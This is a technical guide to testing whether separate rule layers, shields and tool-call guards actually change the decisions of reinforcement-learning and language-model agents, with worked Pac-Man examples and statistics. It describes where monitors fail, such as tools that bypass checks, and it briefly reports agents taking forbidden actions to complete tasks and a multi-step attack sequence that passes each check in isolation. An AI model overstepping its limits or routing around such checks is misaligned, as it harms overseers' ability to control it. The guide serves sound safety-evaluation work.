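# Testing whether the rule layer drives decisions in neurosymbolic ethical agents: ablation, intervention counts and execution traces

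## Systems with a separate rule layer, and what it means for a rule to change a decision

A neurosymbolic agent combines a part that has learned from data with a part that applies explicit, human-readable rules to symbols. The learned part might be a neural network that recognises pedestrians or a language model that plans a journey. Designers often put moral, legal or safety rules in a separate component, called a *rule layer*, that checks or restricts the agent's actions. Rule layers exist for simulated armed drones, small humanoid robots, game-playing programs and, most recently, language models that send payments and change flight bookings.

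A separate rule layer is appealing because anyone can open it and read what the agent must not do. But a readable rule may have no effect on the agent's decisions. If a car has an explicit rule against running red lights, but its learned driving would have stopped at them anyway, the rule changes nothing, however often the software consults it. Whether rules drive decisions therefore has to be tested empirically, which requires knowing where in the agent the rules sit and what would count as a changed decision.

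### One decision, from input to action

The arcade game Pac-Man provides a small but complete example. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, trained a program to play it and then imposed one rule from outside: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In the ordinary game, ghosts eat Pac-Man on contact unless he has just swallowed a power pellet, which makes them "scared" and lets him eat them for 200 points each. Each food pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each move subtracts one. These points are the *reward*, the numerical signal the program learns from. It learns a *policy*, which chooses an action for each situation, here by estimating the total future reward of each available move and taking the move with the highest estimate.

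A decision starts with a localisation module, which identifies the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether a ghost is scared, and which moves the walls allow. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is at column 2, row 5. The module's output goes to the rule layer, which Neufeld and colleagues call a normative supervisor. This layer contains definitions that determine which moves break the ban. A ghost one step away from the cell north of Pac-Man is "in range" to the north, and moving north with a scared ghost in that range counts as eating it. From the ban and these definitions, a theorem prover called SPINdle derives a ban on moving north. The layer removes that move from the list, the policy picks the best remaining move, and the game executes it.

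The definitions are deliberately cautious. A blocked move does not count as a saved ghost, because the ghost might have moved away, and then the move north would have harmed nobody. The facts are as reliable as they can be because they come directly from the game's own variables. A robot has to get its facts from sensors and trained networks, so they may be wrong.

The rules and definitions that a layer applies make up its *norm base*. Neufeld and colleagues write theirs in defeasible deontic logic, whose terms stay fairly close to ordinary usage:

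- An *obligation* requires something. A *prohibition* is an obligation to refrain, so forbidding an act and requiring its omission come to the same thing.
- A *permission* is weak if no rule forbids the act, and strong if a rule explicitly exempts the act from a ban that would otherwise hold.
- A *constitutive norm* is a definition of the form "this counts as that", such as the one that makes a move north count as eating.
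- A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. A therapist's duty of confidentiality is defeasible if a foreseeable danger to the patient can outweigh it.

SPINdle logs whether each rule applied, was defeated by another rule, or was discarded because its conditions did not hold. The supervisor also uses these logs when the rules forbid every move, as can happen when ghosts surround Pac-Man. It tries each move, subtracts the number of defeated rules from the number that applied, and passes the policy the moves with the best score.

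Neufeld and colleagues applied this supervisor, with the same rule, to two policies. The "safe" policy was trained by an algorithm that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoids all ghosts. The "hungry" policy was trained by an algorithm that did distinguish them, and it hunts scared ghosts for points, so only this policy has learned to do what the rule forbids. Each policy trained on 250 games and then played test batches of 1,000, in a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two randomly moving ghosts. The highest possible score is generally 2,170, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts, so obeying the rule can lower the score by up to 800 points.

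### Where designers put the rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, an early design for armed drones, sits between the controller that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. An evidence stage turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, for instance that the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor then tests the proposal against every active prohibition from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and suppresses the attack if it breaches any of them. If it breaches none, the drone still holds fire unless at least one obligation requires force. If the attack passes both tests, another routine searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage.

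In one simulated scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because a cemetery is a cultural landmark. The demonstration is less informative than it looks, because the controller's default in this scenario was to attack every identified enemy, so any refusal would change its decision. The design is still useful for testing because each constraint has an on/off flag, so a tester could disable one rule and keep the others active.

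*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a robot architecture that applies its rules to the predicted outcomes of actions rather than to the actions themselves. Its Ethical Layer generates alternative behaviours, simulates where each would leave the robot and any human nearby, and scores the results. In the experiments, one small humanoid robot carried the layer and another stood in for the human. About once a second, the layer compared up to five destinations. For each, it scored the robot and the human separately from 0 to 1, based on how far they would end up from a dangerous spot. The destination's value was the sum of both scores if the human had given no order and was not heading for danger, and otherwise the human's score alone. The layer ran continuously but overrode the robot's current goal only when the values of the best and worst destinations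 differed by more than 0.2.

In reinforcement learning, a rule layer that blocks or replaces actions that break a formal safety specification is called a *shield*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before the agent starts, from a coarse model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, which can require, for example, that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield rules out any action after which the environment could force a violation, so a blocked action may look harmless when it is blocked. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

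Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the policy, and *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines both positions exactly. Let A be the set of all actions, h the history so far, o the current observation, π the policy and S the shield.

- A *pre-shield* takes h and o and returns a set of allowed actions, S(h, o) ⊆ A. The policy has to choose from that set, so the agent executes π(h, o, S(h, o)).
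- A *post-shield* takes h, o and the action a that the policy has already chosen, and returns the action to execute, S(h, o, a). A shield that interferes as little as possible returns a itself whenever a is safe.

By these definitions, the Pac-Man supervisor occupies the same position as a pre-shield, except that it computes its verdicts at every step instead of in advance. The ethical governor is effectively a post-shield, though it isn't called one.

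*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design, GRACE, that uses both positions. A Moral Module derives a set of permitted action types from the observed facts. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the learned agent, receives that set and proposes a concrete action. A Guard then checks the proposal against the same set and can send it back.

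Their worked example is a language model that serves as a therapy assistant. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The norm base at first contains a default rule to protect sensitive data, in this case the patient's location, and under that rule the assistant does nothing. After a human overseer objects, the norm base gains a stronger default rule to report foreseeable risks of harm. If the patient also pleads with the assistant not to intervene, the reason to report conflicts with the reason to respect the patient's wish. No priority ranks one above the other, so reporting and not reporting both remain permitted. The learned module therefore still makes the choice, even though several rules have fired. If it decides to report and proposes to dial a number, the Guard can reject the call if the number is not an emergency line.

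*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes an earlier relative of GRACE in which rules can do more than filter actions. A delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot has a duty not to push them off, which a shield can enforce by removing moves. If a person is in the water, the robot has a duty to rescue them, which a shield cannot enforce just by forbidding moves. For that duty, the rule changes which learned component controls the robot, as the reasoning unit calls on a network trained to carry out rescues.

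### Rule checks on tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out, so a rule layer can check each call before it takes effect. *Soteria* (2026) stages each proposed call, checks its arguments against the specifications, and either commits the call or rejects it with a reason, after which the model tries again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses lighter gates, which are small Python conditions on the call's arguments and the state of the database.

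The designs differ in where the facts come from and in what applies the rules. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model extracts certain facts about the call, such as the origin of a parameter, and explicit predicates make the decision. *NOMOS* (2026) uses only facts from real tool results and user turns, never the model's own claims, and runs no language model when making the decision. PolicyGuard, a rival of *NOMOS*, compiles a policy document into human-readable checklists for each tool, but relies on a language model to enforce them. Switching PolicyGuard off would therefore remove a second model along with the rules, so comparing results with and without it could not separate their effects.

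Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a more elaborate layer for a simulated medical-evacuation agent. The agent sorts evacuation requests, picks landing zones, asks for clearances and shares casualty records with allied hospitals. Its planner can be a script or a language model, and the layer is the same for both. A "canonicaliser" rewrites every proposed call as an event in a standard format and keeps a model of the world up to date. Three monitors read the event:

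- The text monitor goes first, because it establishes which records contain casualty identifiers, and other rules depend on that. It looks for official markings and for words on a fixed list. It also objects to the release of a supposedly sanitised summary that still contains such identifiers.
- The spatial monitor treats terrain and computer networks as one graph. The same kind of query finds a landing zone within, say, four kilometres of a threat with no masking terrain between them, and an open data channel through which a casualty record could reach a partner without clearance for it.
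- The temporal monitor looks back over the mission. A launch needs a recent clearance and a recent launch authority, and for an urgent casualty it must come within the hour.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts (satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, violated), and a composer takes the worst verdict from the three monitors. The shield refuses every definite violation. Depending on its setting, it either passes presumed violations to a human operator or refuses them too. To reach a verdict, the system applies the call to a shadow copy of the world model, reads the monitors and rolls the copy back, so a refused call does not affect the mission. Each refusal includes a provenance record of which monitors determined the verdict and which conditions brought the rule into force.

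The rules have to work together because the violations are spread over several calls. In the leading example, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the forward line, amends the cargo manifest to mention ammunition in its free text, and crosses the line. Each call is admissible by itself, but the sequence flies ammunition under a medical emblem, so the shield has to stop the crossing. The test set for this agent contains nine such attack sequences and nine harmless ones, with 65 tool calls in total.

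Neither the evacuation agent nor the Pac-Man agent relies on a trained network for its facts. The Pac-Man agent gets them from the game, and the evacuation agent's text monitor is a word list. Both cases are therefore useful for testing rules against policies, but we can learn little from them about perception.

### Rules with no layer to switch off

Many systems have norms but no rule layer. When developers train a language model on human ratings, or on feedback guided by written principles, what it learns about norms is stored in the same weights as everything else. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem, because a single opaque function does both the practical and the moral reasoning. Deleting a sentence from the written principles has no effect on such a model until somebody retrains it, and retraining may change it in other ways too. Neufeld and colleagues make the same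 complaint about reinforcement learning, where every change of norms means training the policy from scratch. Their own "safe" Pac-Man has this problem, since its restraint towards ghosts is encoded in its weights and cannot be switched off separately.

Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a separate layer is an engineering choice. Its functions could be spread through a robot's ordinary control modules, and they think animals probably use the same mechanisms for ethical decisions as for all others. They keep the layer separate so that engineers can check it independently of the controller, replace it, and use its data to explain a decision afterwards. Separation also makes it possible to compare the robot's behaviour with the layer on and off.

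### Four claims and the but-for test

Even with a layer to switch, "the rules governed this decision" can mean four different things:

- The layer ran. The reasoner evaluated this decision.
- The layer restricted the options. At least one available action was missing from the permitted set.
- The layer changed the action. The agent did something other than what the policy would have done without the layer. Such a decision is an *intervention*.
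- A particular rule changed the action. With that one rule gone and the rest in place, the agent would have acted differently.

In the Pac-Man example with the scared ghost two cells to the north, suppose the hungry policy values the move north at 640 and the move east at 590, while the safe policy values north at 410 and east at 455. All other moves score lower. Under either policy, the layer runs, derives the ban and removes the move north, so Pac-Man goes east. The facts, the proof and the permitted moves are identical in the two cases. But the layer changed the decision only under the hungry policy, because the safe policy would have chosen east anyway. This difference doesn't appear in the layer's own records because it depends on what each policy would have done without the layer.

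The *but-for test*, named after the legal test for causation, compares the action the agent executed with the action it would have taken without the rule layer, given the same history, observation and random draws. If the two actions differ, the layer changed the decision. Testing a single rule r in a norm base N means comparing the action under N with the action under N without r. The test can miss a rule that agreed with the policy, so a negative result needs careful interpretation.

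How to obtain the "without" action depends on where the layer sits. With a post-shield, it is the policy's proposal, which is already on record. With a pre-shield, the policy chooses only among permitted actions, so the tester has to query it a second time with the full set of actions, π(h, o, A). Cano Córdoba defines a pre-shield as interfering when it disallows an action that the agent would take without restrictions. If the policy chooses at random, this definition covers every situation in which the shield blocks any action of non-zero probability, even when the policy happens to draw a permitted one, so it includes more cases than a count of the actions that actually changed. In GRACE, the learned module sees the permitted set before it proposes anything, so comparing its proposal with the executed action measures only the Guard's effect and misses any earlier effect of the Moral Module.

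Cano Córdoba also describes a *transparent shield*, which allows everything. It is a useful baseline because a tester can swap it for the real shield without changing the rest of the agent. He proves that a correct shield with the least possible interference never interferes with a policy that already complies. A count of zero interventions therefore does not show that the layer is broken, because the policy may already comply.

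The top claim of the four does not always include the ones below it, because a single rule can make a difference to a decision even when the layer as a whole does not. For example, if Pac-Man has a second rule, a strong permission to eat the orange ghost, and the ghost to the north is orange, the hungry policy goes north both without the layer and with both rules. The layer as a whole therefore changes nothing. But if only the permission is removed, the ban applies again and sends Pac-Man east, so the permission does affect the decision.

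Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What to compare or inspect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The layer ran | The reasoner's entry for the decision | Reading the *firing log*, the record of which rules applied, met defeat or dropped out |
| The layer restricted the options | Available actions against permitted actions | Reading the log together with both sets of actions |
| The layer changed the action | Executed action against the policy's unrestricted choice in the same situation | Counting interventions, decision by decision; *ablation*, which disables the layer and compares behaviour over whole runs |
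| A particular rule changed the action | Executed action with the full norm base against the action without that rule | Removing or altering one rule; the *proof*, the chain of facts and rules behind a verdict, suggests which rule to try |

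## Preparing the test: what to record and what to check first

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

"The rules govern the agent" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies which of the four claims is meant, the policy, the norm base, the situations and a numerical threshold. For example, a testable claim about Pac-Man is that the ban on eating ghosts changes at least 1% of moves with the hungry policy over 1,000 games in the standard maze. If the whole confidence interval around the measured rate lies below 1%, the claim is false. If the interval straddles 1%, the test was too small to settle the question. The policy must be specified because the result may differ for the safe policy.

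The tester should fix the number before seeing results. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, does this for the closely related question of whether a language-model agent that helps a bank check its credit models finds anything that the bank's automatic tests miss. The planned pilot has 24 outputs and fails if fewer than 20 are structurally complete, or if the two reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, falls below 0.60 on any type of judgement.

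The plan also specifies how to score a missing output. Suppose an agent finds one of two faults and returns an unusable answer about the other. Its miss rate is 0 if the unusable answer is excluded and 0.5 if it is counted as a miss. The same problem arises whenever a rule layer's refusal sends the agent into a loop or a timeout. Discarding those runs may remove the ones in which the layer had the largest effect.

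### The record for each decision

The but-for test compares two actions, so the log has to contain both, along with enough context to reproduce the decision later.

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the decision, the time, and the random seed |
| Input | The observation and the history that the agent had at that moment |
| Extracted facts | The symbols that the rules received, where each came from, and who issued any approval among them |
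| Unrestricted choice | What the policy would do with every action available |
| Permitted set | The actions that the layer left open |
| Verdict | The result for each rule, with a separate mark for "not evaluated" |
| Executed action | What actually happened, according to the environment or the tool |
| Versions | Policy, norm base, layer software, test harness |

Ordinary logs rarely hold all of this. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, surveyed more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. The closest to complete was the log format of Open Policy Agent, a rule engine in production use. It includes the input, the result and the version of the rules, but nothing about the learned model involved or the origin of the features. Fields added later will be missing from old runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores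 go out of date, describes a test harness whose output format was revised 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis needed a field that nobody had recorded.

The executed action needs its own entry because a verdict doesn't show that the action ran. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied a layer that saves each decision to a database before answering the agent. Across 70 runs, most of them with deliberate crashes, freezes or network failures, the agents' side sent 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the layer recorded a decision but the requester never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client software's two-second limit. When that limit passes, the software either refuses the call or runs it without a verdict, depending on its settings. A log entry marked "allowed" may therefore belong to a call that never ran.

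Each line should also identify the program that wrote it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked 2,334 published records of agents handling airline bookings. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grading program, which replays the reference solution in the same environment. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Comparing "executed" with "unrestricted" actions in such records would partly measure the grader's actions.

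Missing facts need their own label. In the medical-evacuation agent described by Kekatos and colleagues, a spatial condition about an object with no known location counts as false, so a record that doesn't exist yet is never "outside its release domain". This convention is reasonable, but it means a missing fact and a reassuring one can lead to the same verdict. In a similar case, when Shaw's layer cannot read its counters, it logs the affected rules as not evaluated instead of as passed.

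Timing errors can also go unnoticed. One tool call often makes several facts true at once, and Kekatos and colleagues warn that a monitor that treats these facts as successive steps will distort every rule with a time limit.

The tester should record the version of the physical model as well as the version of the rules, because the model can become inaccurate even when nobody edits a rule. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield for a vehicle depends on assumptions about braking and tyre friction, which stop being true as parts wear. With these versions and the values that the rules read, a tester can recompute any verdict offline, as *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proves for its own design. If one of those values was wrong, recomputing will give the same wrong verdict.

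### Why a pre-shield needs an extra query

With a post-shield, the tester only has to save the policy's proposal. A pre-shield leaves no such proposal, and the tester cannot work it out from the agent's behaviour. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a policy that picks among discrete actions at random:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), summing over the safe actions a′

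Here π(a | s) is the probability that the unrestricted policy takes action a in situation s. The function φ is 1 if the layer has verified the action as safe and 0 otherwise. Blocked actions get a probability of zero, and the division rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose the layer blocks north. Without the mask, one policy would go north with probability 0.50, east with 0.30 and west with 0.20. Another would go north with probability 0.05, east with 0.57 and west with 0.38. After masking, both go east with probability 0.6 and west with 0.4. The layer overrides half of the first policy's decisions and a twentieth of the second's, but their masked behaviour is identical, so they can't be distinguished by observing the shielded agent.

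The tester makes the second query, with the full set of actions, in different ways depending on the policy. If the mask is the last step of a neural network, the network already computes the unmasked probabilities, and the tester only needs to save them. If the policy is a language model that reads its permitted options in the prompt, the tester has to call it again with a prompt that lists all the actions. That call should run on a copy of the agent so that it doesn't enter the agent's memory or trigger a tool.

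If the agent chooses actions at random, one draw from the full distribution and one from the masked distribution can differ even when the first action was permitted. The log will then show an intervention that the rules didn't cause. Reusing the same random number doesn't always prevent this. For a policy that follows the formula above, the tester can instead draw from the full distribution first, execute that action if the layer permits it, and draw from the masked distribution only if it doesn't. This keeps the agent's action probabilities the same, and the two actions differ only when the layer blocked the original one.

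Published intervention rates don't always measure how often the rule layer changed the agent's action. For shields that correct an action after the agent chooses it, Krasowski and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of steps in which the action changed. For masking, they use the same name for the average size of the safe action set, relative to its size when the system is at rest. You can answer the but-for question only with the first measure.

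### Checking that every consequential action reaches the layer

An action that bypasses the layer leaves no entry in the layer's log, so the log can show no violations even when the agent has taken forbidden actions. Bypasses also distort the intervention rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 800 of them through the layer, and the layer changes 40. The log gives an intervention rate of 5%, but the rate over all actions is 4%, and nobody has checked the 200 actions that bypassed the layer.

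Kekatos and colleagues audited the five tools their agent could use to place a casualty record and found that three skipped the spatial check. Each gap had come to light through a different accident, so they added a coverage test that uses every such tool to try to place a record somewhere forbidden and passes only if the tool refuses. All five tools now pass. The rules had been correct throughout, and an independent engine had confirmed the time-based ones, but checking the rules could not have revealed that some tools never applied the spatial ones.

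The same procedure works for other agents. The tester lists the effects that the rules restrict, then every tool or command that can produce each effect, and tries a forbidden version of each in simulation. The tester should repeat this whenever somebody adds a tool. The check should come early, because Kekatos and colleagues found their enforcement defects after finishing the rest of the evaluation and had to produce every number again.

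A stronger safeguard is to give the agent no way to act except through the layer. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* assumes that access credentials force every registered consequential action through the layer, so coverage doesn't depend on programmers remembering to call it. Where that is impractical, the tester can compare the layer's log with an independent record of what ran. Shaw assumes full coverage and doesn't measure it, but points to guardscope, a tool that uses the operating system's record to sort actions into checked, bypassed and prevented.

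### Testing the test harness

The harness is the software that runs the agent through scenarios, switches the rule layer on and off, and scores the outcome. Its errors tend to produce believable numbers. Kekatos and colleagues report several defects in theirs, each of which could invalidate an episode without an error message.

Three earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's evaluation harness passed all of their own checks (15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62) but contained nine defects between them. In one, the comparison program never ran the candidate it was supposed to compare, so every comparison passed. The equivalent in an ablation test would be an off switch that isn't connected to the rule layer. The agent would behave the same whichever way the switch was set, and the tester would conclude that the rules do nothing.

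Liu found a subtler case on a public leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks that involve the database. The benchmark only graded conversations that ended in a particular way, and the general agent often ended them differently. As a result, the benchmark graded only 51% of that agent's episodes, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining episodes under the same rule, the gap disappeared. A rule layer can easily change how episodes end, so a tester should report the share of runs that were graded, separately for runs with the layer on and off.

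A few control runs catch many of these errors:

- Run the agent twice with a transparent shield and the same random seed. Any difference between the runs is noise from the harness or the environment.
- Replace the policy with a script that always proposes a forbidden action. Wherever a permitted alternative exists, the harness should count an intervention every time.
- Break the layer on purpose, for instance by deleting the ban, and confirm that the harness notices.

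Shaw introduced a deliberate fault of this kind by setting the database to confirm entries before saving them safely. Crashes then lost seven decisions over five runs. The log's built-in integrity check passed every time because the missing entries were the newest, which left the remaining chain shorter but intact. Shaw's separate checker, which compared the log with what the clients had been told, found all seven. Without this control, Shaw's finding of no losses in the main experiment would have been much weaker evidence. Ahmadi Achachlouei likewise planted 16 known defects in the harness, and three went undetected until new checks targeted them.

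The scenarios need testing as well. Kekatos and colleagues supplemented their hand-written cases with a scenario generator, both for the evacuation agent and for a second agent that plans supply convoys. The generator varied distances, terrain, the timing of clearances and the position of irrelevant calls. Each harmless scenario differed from its violating counterpart only in the parameter that determined whether there was a violation. The generated scenarios exposed a mismatch in which two parts of the rule layer looked up the same authorisation under different names. In the hand-written attack no authorisation existed, so both lookups failed and the refusal looked correct. In the generated harmless cases the authorisation did exist, but the layer refused all 33 legitimate requests.

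This bug makes it harder to test whether rules drive decisions, because it raises the intervention count. All 33 refusals would have counted as decisions that the layer changed, even though the written rule permitted the requests. A test set therefore needs many cases in which the rule applies and its conditions are met, as well as cases in which the agent breaks the rule.

### Choosing the number of cases

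The layer stopped all nine hand-written attacks under its stricter setting. How often might it still fail? The usual textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is no help, because with no failures it shrinks to exactly zero, as though nine cases had proved perfection. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for such small counts:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

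Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p̂ is zero, the interval runs from zero to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84). For nine cases the upper end is 3.84/12.84, or 29.9%, so a layer that let through nearly three attacks in ten could still have produced this result.

| Cases with no failure | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
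| 9 | 29.9% |
| 30 | 11.4% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 210 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 1.0% |

The generated suite had 400 scenarios for each agent. The full layer missed no violations, with an upper bound of 1.8%, and refused no harmless scenarios, with an upper bound of 2.0%. These bounds are higher than the 1.0% in the table because misses can only happen in scenarios that contain a violation, and false refusals only in harmless ones. They correspond to roughly 210 violating and 190 harmless scenarios. The bounds apply only to the seven families of scenario that the generator varies, so they provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

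The same arithmetic applies to interventions. If the rule layer never changes a move in nine test games, it could still change a move in almost 30% of games in the long run.

The cases also have to be independent, and successive decisions in one run usually aren't. Shaw's main experiment returned 125,112 decisions without losing one. Shaw rejects the loss rate of below 0.0024% that this would imply if the decisions were independent, because the danger is concentrated around each fault and most fault types occurred only five times. With zero losses in five events, the Wilson upper bound on the loss rate is 43%. For Pac-Man, the sensible unit is likewise the game rather than the move.

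To support a claim that an event happens in fewer than 1% of cases, a tester needs 381 independent cases in which it never happens. Ahmadi Achachlouei uses a one-sided bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which lowers the requirement to 299. The planned pilot has 12 independent families of cases with two variants each. Variants of the same family don't count as separate cases, so even if the pilot found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

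## Switching the whole layer off

The most direct way to test a rule layer is to run the agent with and without it and compare the results. This ablation is usually *closed loop*, meaning each action changes the next situation, so one blocked move can alter the rest of a game. The results therefore include a decision's delayed effects, which a decision-by-decision comparison misses, but they don't show how many decisions the layer changed.

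### Matching the runs

The tester freezes the trained policy, chooses a set of starting situations and random seeds, and runs each one twice, once with the layer on and once with it off. Let H be a measure of harm, such as ghosts eaten per game. Over n pairs of runs, the layer's effect on harm is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (H_off,i − H_on,i)

A positive Δ means the layer reduced harm. Comparing runs in pairs removes the variation between easy and hard starting situations, which could hide a small effect. To get a confidence interval, the tester can repeatedly draw whole pairs at random, with replacement, and recompute Δ each time. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses this method to compare simulated people whose profiles include a rule with the same people without it.

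If the outcome is yes or no, the exact McNemar test is suitable. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses it to compare language-model agents with and without a warning system. The test ignores pairs in which both runs ended the same way. If the layer has no effect, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either condition. If six pairs differ and all six favour the layer, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

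Using the same seed keeps two runs identical only until the layer first changes an action. After that, the program may draw its random numbers in a different order, so the ghosts may move differently for reasons unrelated to the rules. Giving the ghosts their own stream of random numbers helps. Language models add further noise because a hosted model can give different answers to the same request. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) measures this noise by running an identical configuration twice, and therefore disregards any difference in test accuracy below 0.048.

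Runs in a pair also need to be the same length. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) compares crime under two enforcement regimes in a simulated society of AI agents. One of the 48-hour runs hit its spending limit at hour 43, so comparing crime totals directly would have made it look more law-abiding just because it was shorter. The study instead counted crimes in each pair only up to the last hour both runs had reached, and it also repeated the affected condition with a higher limit.

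### Measuring harm, success and cost

A layer can strongly affect one measure without affecting another. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) reports an ablation of a layer that must approve an agent's code. Without the layer, the agent completed as many tasks but broke policy more often, because the model sometimes took a forbidden action to finish a task. Measuring only completed tasks would have missed this effect.

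Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, report a similar case in Pac-Man. Their shield blocks any move whose risk of being caught by a ghost is too high relative to the safest available move. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, Pac-Man won no games with or without the shield, which looked only ten steps ahead. That wasn't far enough to stop the ghosts from eventually surrounding him. But the average score still rose from −129 to 340, because the shield often saved him from being caught.

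The harm measure has to be independent of the layer. Otherwise it disappears when the layer is off, and it misses the same violations as the layer when the layer is on. *LabGuard* (2026), which describes a rule layer for laboratory robots, scores outcomes with a separate program. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak policy, the full layer reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, while the average time per episode rose from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds. The layer would have much less to prevent with a competent policy on ordinary tasks.

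### What should replace the layer

Researchers usually replace the rule layer with a transparent shield instead of deleting it, since deletion might also change the format of the agent's input or the list of tools the agent can see. Comparing the transparent shield with the real layer measures the effect of everything the layer does, including any delays it causes and any messages it sends to the agent.

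A transparent shield can't show whether the content of the rules matters, because any interference might have had a similar effect. Pac-Man might eat fewer ghosts if something kept interrupting the chase at random. To find out, the tester can replace the layer with one that blocks random moves at the same rate. If the real layer removes a move in 3% of decisions, so does the substitute. Matching this rate may not be enough, because the real layer often blocks the hungry policy's top-ranked move, whereas a random blocker will mostly remove moves that the policy wouldn't have chosen. A fairer substitute also blocks the policy's top-ranked move as often as the real layer does.

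*Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) uses a more refined version of this control, a *sham rule*. In the study, a person who collects human judgements to train a model can steer the result by choosing who judges which items. One rule limits this steering by grouping items with similar content and setting quotas for each group. The sham rule keeps the group sizes and each judge's quotas but shuffles the items between groups. The collector could shift the results by 6.54 points under the sham rule and by 4.99 under the real one. The difference of 1.55 points (interval 0.57 to 2.64) is the part of the rule's effect that comes from grouping similar content.

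When the agent is a language model, the wording of a refusal may matter as much as the refusal itself. Panthi and Abdelfattah's system blocks nothing, but adds a warning and a list of other tools to try when a tool returns something implausible, such as a negative price. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Without the list of tools, the warning had no measurable benefit, and extra detail about the fault made no detectable difference. If a rule layer suggests alternatives, much of its effect on task success could likewise come from those suggestions.

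*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) separates the effect of blocking proposals from the effect of revising the plan after a refusal, using negotiations with 50 paired profiles. Without any control, the agent broke the rules in 94% of episodes and reached a valid agreement in 6%. With the rules in the prompt, it broke them in 98%. A layer that only blocked proposals eliminated violations and raised valid agreements to 60%. Adding a component that revised the plan after a refusal raised them to 94% and cut the average length of a negotiation from 8.5 rounds to 3.1. Switching off both parts together would make the whole improvement look like the effect of the rules.

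A tester can sometimes separate a layer's direct effect from its effect on the agent's behaviour without another run. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) examines a verifier that accepts or rejects an agent's work at the end of a task. The share of episodes that wrongly passed as finished was 58.30% without the verifier and 20.96% with it. If the rejections in the recorded runs are ignored, the share is 57.21%. So 36.24 points of the improvement come from the rejections and only 1.09 points from differences in how the agent worked. This method works because the verifier acts last. A layer that blocks moves during a game changes the rest of the game, so ignoring its verdicts afterwards would not show how the game would have gone without it.

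### Pac-Man under two policies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the ban on eating ghosts under the hungry policy, under the safe policy and with an agent that moves at random. Each row covers 1,000 games, and the last column gives the combined figure for blue and orange ghosts.

| Policy | Layer | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Off | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
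| Hungry | On | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Safe | Off | 90.5% | 1,208.1 | 0.067 |
| Safe | On | 91.4% | 1,216.7 | 0.020 |
| Random | Off | 0% | −445.4 | 0.014 |
| Random | On | 0% | −449.1 | 0.003 |

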